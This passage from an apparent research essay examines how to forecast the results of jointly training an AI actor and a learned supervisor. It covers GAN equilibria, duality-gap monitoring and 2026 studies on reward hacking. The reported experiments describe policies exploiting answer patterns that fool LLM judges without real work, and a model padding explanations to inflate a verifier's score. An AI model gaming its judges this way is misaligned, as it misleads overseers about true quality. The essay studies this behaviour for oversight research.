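A fast method that always predicted an equilibrium correctly would also find one quickly, so these results make such a method very unlikely. But they concern worst-case functions, and many GANs train well. A forecast also doesn't have to specify the final weights. It could predict only whether the answers will be careful or showy, which may be much easier.

Training may not end at an equilibrium at all. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, give a small example in which x tries to lower this quantity and y tries to raise it:

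Φ(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

Here ε is a small positive number. Without the ε term, this is the smallest GAN, which moves in a circle if the steps are infinitely small. With the term, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x + ε(y − y³), so the squared distance from the centre, x² + y², changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). Around a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8. These averages are equal when r² = 4/3. The pair drifts towards that circle from either side, so from almost any start it ends up circling at a distance of about 1.15 from the centre. Both players' gradients are zero only at the centre, and the pair moves away from it.

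Hsieh and colleagues proved that a family of training methods, including some designed to stop the circling in the plain game xy, gets stuck in a loop of this kind. Alternating the updates or giving one player several updates per turn doesn't help. The proof assumes that the steps shrink over time, but constant steps and Adam, a popular optimiser, also failed to escape the loop in simulations.

In Hsieh and colleagues' second example, a good solution exists and is stable, but a loop around it repels the pair. If training starts outside that loop, the pair is very unlikely to reach the solution. Local convergence theorems, such as those based on eigenvalues, would hold here but give the wrong forecast for most starting points. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such loops occur in large GANs.

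Even with a fixed reward, the actor's best response can be hard to predict. Xu (2025) proved in *The Policy Cliff* that a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the best policy if each situation has a single best action and still has one under slightly different rewards. When two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the best policy from one to the other.

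Suppose a supervisor scores careful and showy answers at 4.00 each. If an update raises the score for showy answers to 4.01, the best policy is to write only showy answers. The actor's reward rises by at most 0.01, so the switch would barely be visible in the reward curve. Xu also proved that a bonus for varied outputs removes this abrupt switch but makes the policy more random. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the share of showy answers in this example would rise only from 50 to 52.5 per cent.

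This matters for joint training because a supervisor's scores keep changing, and switches like this can break the guarantee that repeated RLHF will settle. But Xu's result describes the best policy, and a real actor that learns in small steps may switch only after a long time, or never.

### The duality gap

During training, engineers can measure how far a pair is from an equilibrium. For a zero-sum game in which a generator's weights u lower M and a discriminator's weights v raise it, the duality gap is

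DG(u, v) = max M(u, v′) − min M(u′, v)

The maximum is over every discriminator v′ and the minimum over every generator u′. The gap equals the most the discriminator could gain by changing alone plus the most the generator could gain by changing alone. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

In the smallest GAN, M is θψ. If both numbers must stay between −1 and 1, the best discriminator achieves |θ| and the best generator achieves −|ψ|, so the gap is |θ| + |ψ|. At θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the gap is 1, but θψ is 0, as it is at the equilibrium, so the players' losses are the same at both points. The gap falls to 0 if the pair spirals inwards, but keeps moving between 1 and about 1.41 if the pair circles the equilibrium at a distance of 1.

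Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed using the duality gap to evaluate GANs. Searching every possible network is infeasible, so they estimate the gap by training a copy of the current discriminator for a fixed number of steps against the frozen generator, then doing the same for the generator. They use separate data for training the GAN, training the copies and computing the gap. On simple artificial data, the gap fell to zero in the runs that converged to the true distribution, and it was large and unstable when the generator kept switching between modes. When a GAN trained on handwritten digits settled on a single digit, the gap was flat but above zero.

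The estimate can be too low because the search may miss the best response. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that computing the exact gap is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* adds that vanishing gradients can make the estimate unreliable, although perturbing the networks slightly beforehand helps. A GAN with a large gap may still produce good images, since Farnia and Ozdaglar's GANs did so without being at a Nash equilibrium.

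There is a more serious limitation when the target is quality. The formula is for zero-sum games, but we can add up the two players' possible gains in any game. For the four cells of the original tax example, this gives:

| Pair | Actor could gain | Supervisor could gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answers, scored by the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful answers, scored by polish | 1 | 3 | 4 |
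| Showy answers, scored by the rule | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Showy answers, scored by polish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is zero at both the good and the bad equilibrium. The GAN that produced a single digit had a gap above zero because a newly trained discriminator could compare its output with real digits. A newly trained supervisor in the bad tax equilibrium, however, would have only the raters' choices between showy answers to learn from, so it would again learn to score by polish. The gap can therefore show whether a pair has settled, but someone with better information has to judge whether the result is good.

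### Forecasting which flaw comes first

Some recent experiments include real forecasts, though only for an actor trained against a fixed judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploitative pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply how often the starting policy produces the pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. They call the product the pattern's exposure.

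Here is an invented example in which the policy writes 256 answers per training step:

| Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 10% | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| C | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |

The policy writes A most often and the judge is most easily fooled by B, but the forecast is C.

Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The only reward came from a language-model judge, while a program with the correct answers, hidden from the policy, recorded the judge's mistakes. They studied 14 known answer patterns that contain no real work but fool some judges. The untrained policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the data, and the researchers rotated these shares so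 that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled the judge.

The 36 main experiments used seven judges. In 12 of them, the policy came to exploit a pattern, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone correctly predicted that pattern in 6 of the 12, and the policy's starting frequency alone did so in 2. The judge's general accuracy was a poor guide. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy was open to exploitation in all three runs, while a related judge with 93.3 per cent accuracy was open to it in only one.

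Ten further runs provide a stricter test, because Lyu and colleagues recorded the predicted pattern and a time window before each one. In four runs, a rule blocked one pattern, and the forecast was right in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 26 per cent it accepted across all answers. In the other six runs, the fine-tuning data contained only two patterns, and the forecast was right every time. All nine correctly predicted patterns took hold within their time windows, although those in the two-pattern runs took only 62 to 73 per cent of the time given by the central estimate.

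The forecast covers only the first pattern. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by the end. Once most answers use one pattern, another can still gain if the judge accepts it more often. No pattern took hold on easy problems, where ordinary answers already earned plenty of reward. The method also needs a list of patterns, so it can't predict one that nobody has thought of.

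### Forecasting the loss of true quality

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much a faulty verifier would harm true quality. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security program allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the data's destination. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so an exact checker can work out which features determined each decision.

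The true score rewards an explanation for citing the features that matter and leaving out the rest. Suppose two of ten features determine a decision. An explanation that cites only those two gets a score of 1. One that cites all ten includes everything that matters, but only a fifth of what it cites is relevant, so it gets about 0.33. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision would give both explanations the maximum score.

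Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of faulty verifier and trained the model against each for 150 steps, while an exact checker scored every output without affecting the training. The model's true score on new cases was 0.731 at the start. When the exact checker provided the reward instead, the score rose to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, a mean of 0.871. The table compares these results with those for several of the faulty verifiers, and gives two figures where there were two runs.

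| Verifier used in training | True score at the end |
|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact checker with one security rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |

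In the first run with the verifier in the last row, the model learned to cite more and more features. The verifier's score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model no learning signal.

To predict the harm, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They also checked whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. Errors that left the ranking mostly intact did little harm, which makes sense because the training method compares answers with each other. Errors that changed the ranking did more harm if the verifier scored explanations too high, since the model could then learn a bad habit that earned extra reward.

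Their formula for the loss of true score is

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards differ enough for the model to learn from them. One can estimate u from a short trial run. In the original experiments, β was 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for harsh ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the predicted loss is 0.22 for a generous verifier and 0.09 for a harsh one.

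These figures came from fitting the formula to finished runs. Arunkumar and colleagues then tested it with different software and two different models. The generous verifier in the last row of the table did harm in all ten new runs, clearly in seven, but the losses were much smaller. A new fit gave β values of 0.565 and 0.175, which would make the losses in the example 0.07 and 0.02. None of the causes they tested explained the difference. Their method therefore predicts fairly well which kinds of error are dangerous, but it can't yet predict how much quality a new system would lose.

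### The missing experiments

Both studies keep the judge fixed. A supervisor that keeps learning may stop accepting a trick before the actor has learned to rely on it. Suppose a trick is rewarded three times per step and takes hold after about 300 rewards, a total within the range that Lyu and colleagues observed, so the actor needs about 100 steps to learn it. Retraining the supervisor every 50 steps on labels that expose the trick may stop the actor in time, but retraining may make no difference if the raters don't notice the trick. Nobody has yet tested such forecasts on a pair where both models learn.

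A good test would use a task whose correct answers are known but hidden from both models. For example, an actor could answer questions about an invented tax code, which it can't have learned in earlier training, and a program could compute the correct answers. Simulated raters would reject a wrong answer if they spotted the error and otherwise choose the more polished answer. The supervisor would learn only from their choices. The engineers who tune the training should not see the correct answers either, because they could use them to choose settings that a real company couldn't find.

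The experiment would vary five things:

| Factor | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Update order | Actor first, supervisor first, both at once |
| Relative learning speed | Ten actor updates per supervisor update, equal numbers, or the reverse |
| Capability gap | Supervisor smaller than the actor, the same size, or larger |
| Task decomposition | Answer alone, answer with the rule quoted, or answer with a trained critic |
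| Evaluator skill | Raters spot 10, 50 or 90 per cent of errors |

Testing every combination of settings with three random seeds would take 729 runs. The main runs by Lyu and colleagues averaged 4.8 hours each on one graphics processor, so 729 runs of that length would take about 3,500 hours. Training two models would take longer, but researchers could start with a small selection of settings.

The game from the first section gives some predictions to test. When one answer is careful and the other is showy, raters who spot 10 per cent of errors prefer the showy one 90 per cent of the time. A supervisor that predicts these raters well will therefore favour showy answers, and changing the update order shouldn't help. If raters spot 90 per cent of errors, a good equilibrium exists, but a pair that starts with almost all showy answers may still settle on showy answers. Update order and learning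 speed could therefore decide whether the pair reaches the good equilibrium.

Before each run, forecasters would register a probability for each outcome, a range of training steps in which they expect it, and ranges for the final reward and the true accuracy. Their forecasts would have to be better than a simple rule, such as always predicting the most common outcome in the pilot runs. After the run, researchers would freeze each model in turn and retrain the other, as in the frozen-verifier test, to check whether the pair had settled. They would then use the hidden answers to check whether it had settled on a good outcome. Researchers should keep the supervisor frozen throughout some runs so that they can compare the existing forecasting methods fairly.

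I think the relative importance of the factors would be the most informative result. If update order and learning speed explain most of the differences, experience with GANs is a better guide than Christiano expected. If task decomposition and evaluator skill explain more, his 2022 objection was right for this kind of system. Researchers should then repeat the test with different software, because the effect sizes Arunkumar and colleagues measured did not carry over. They should also use human raters in at least some of the runs.

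The Alignment Project, an international fund backed by the UK AI Security Institute and other government, industry and philanthropic funders, could pay for such work. It offers researchers up to £1 million. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. About £27 million was available, and a second round was due that summer.

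Several of the UK AI Security Institute's research agendas for the fund cover parts of the problem. *Economic Theory and Game Theory* calls for ways of directing AI agents to desirable equilibria and for studies of how far proposals depend on the choice of equilibrium concept. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* includes tests of oversight methods such as debate, and *Learning Theory* covers how training dynamics affect what a model learns. Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, describes a similar plan by the institute's own alignment team, which aims to train honest AI systems by combining theory about training equilibria with evidence from actual training. Experiments with registered forecasts would fit that plan well, though funding for the general subject doesn't guarantee that anyone will run them.
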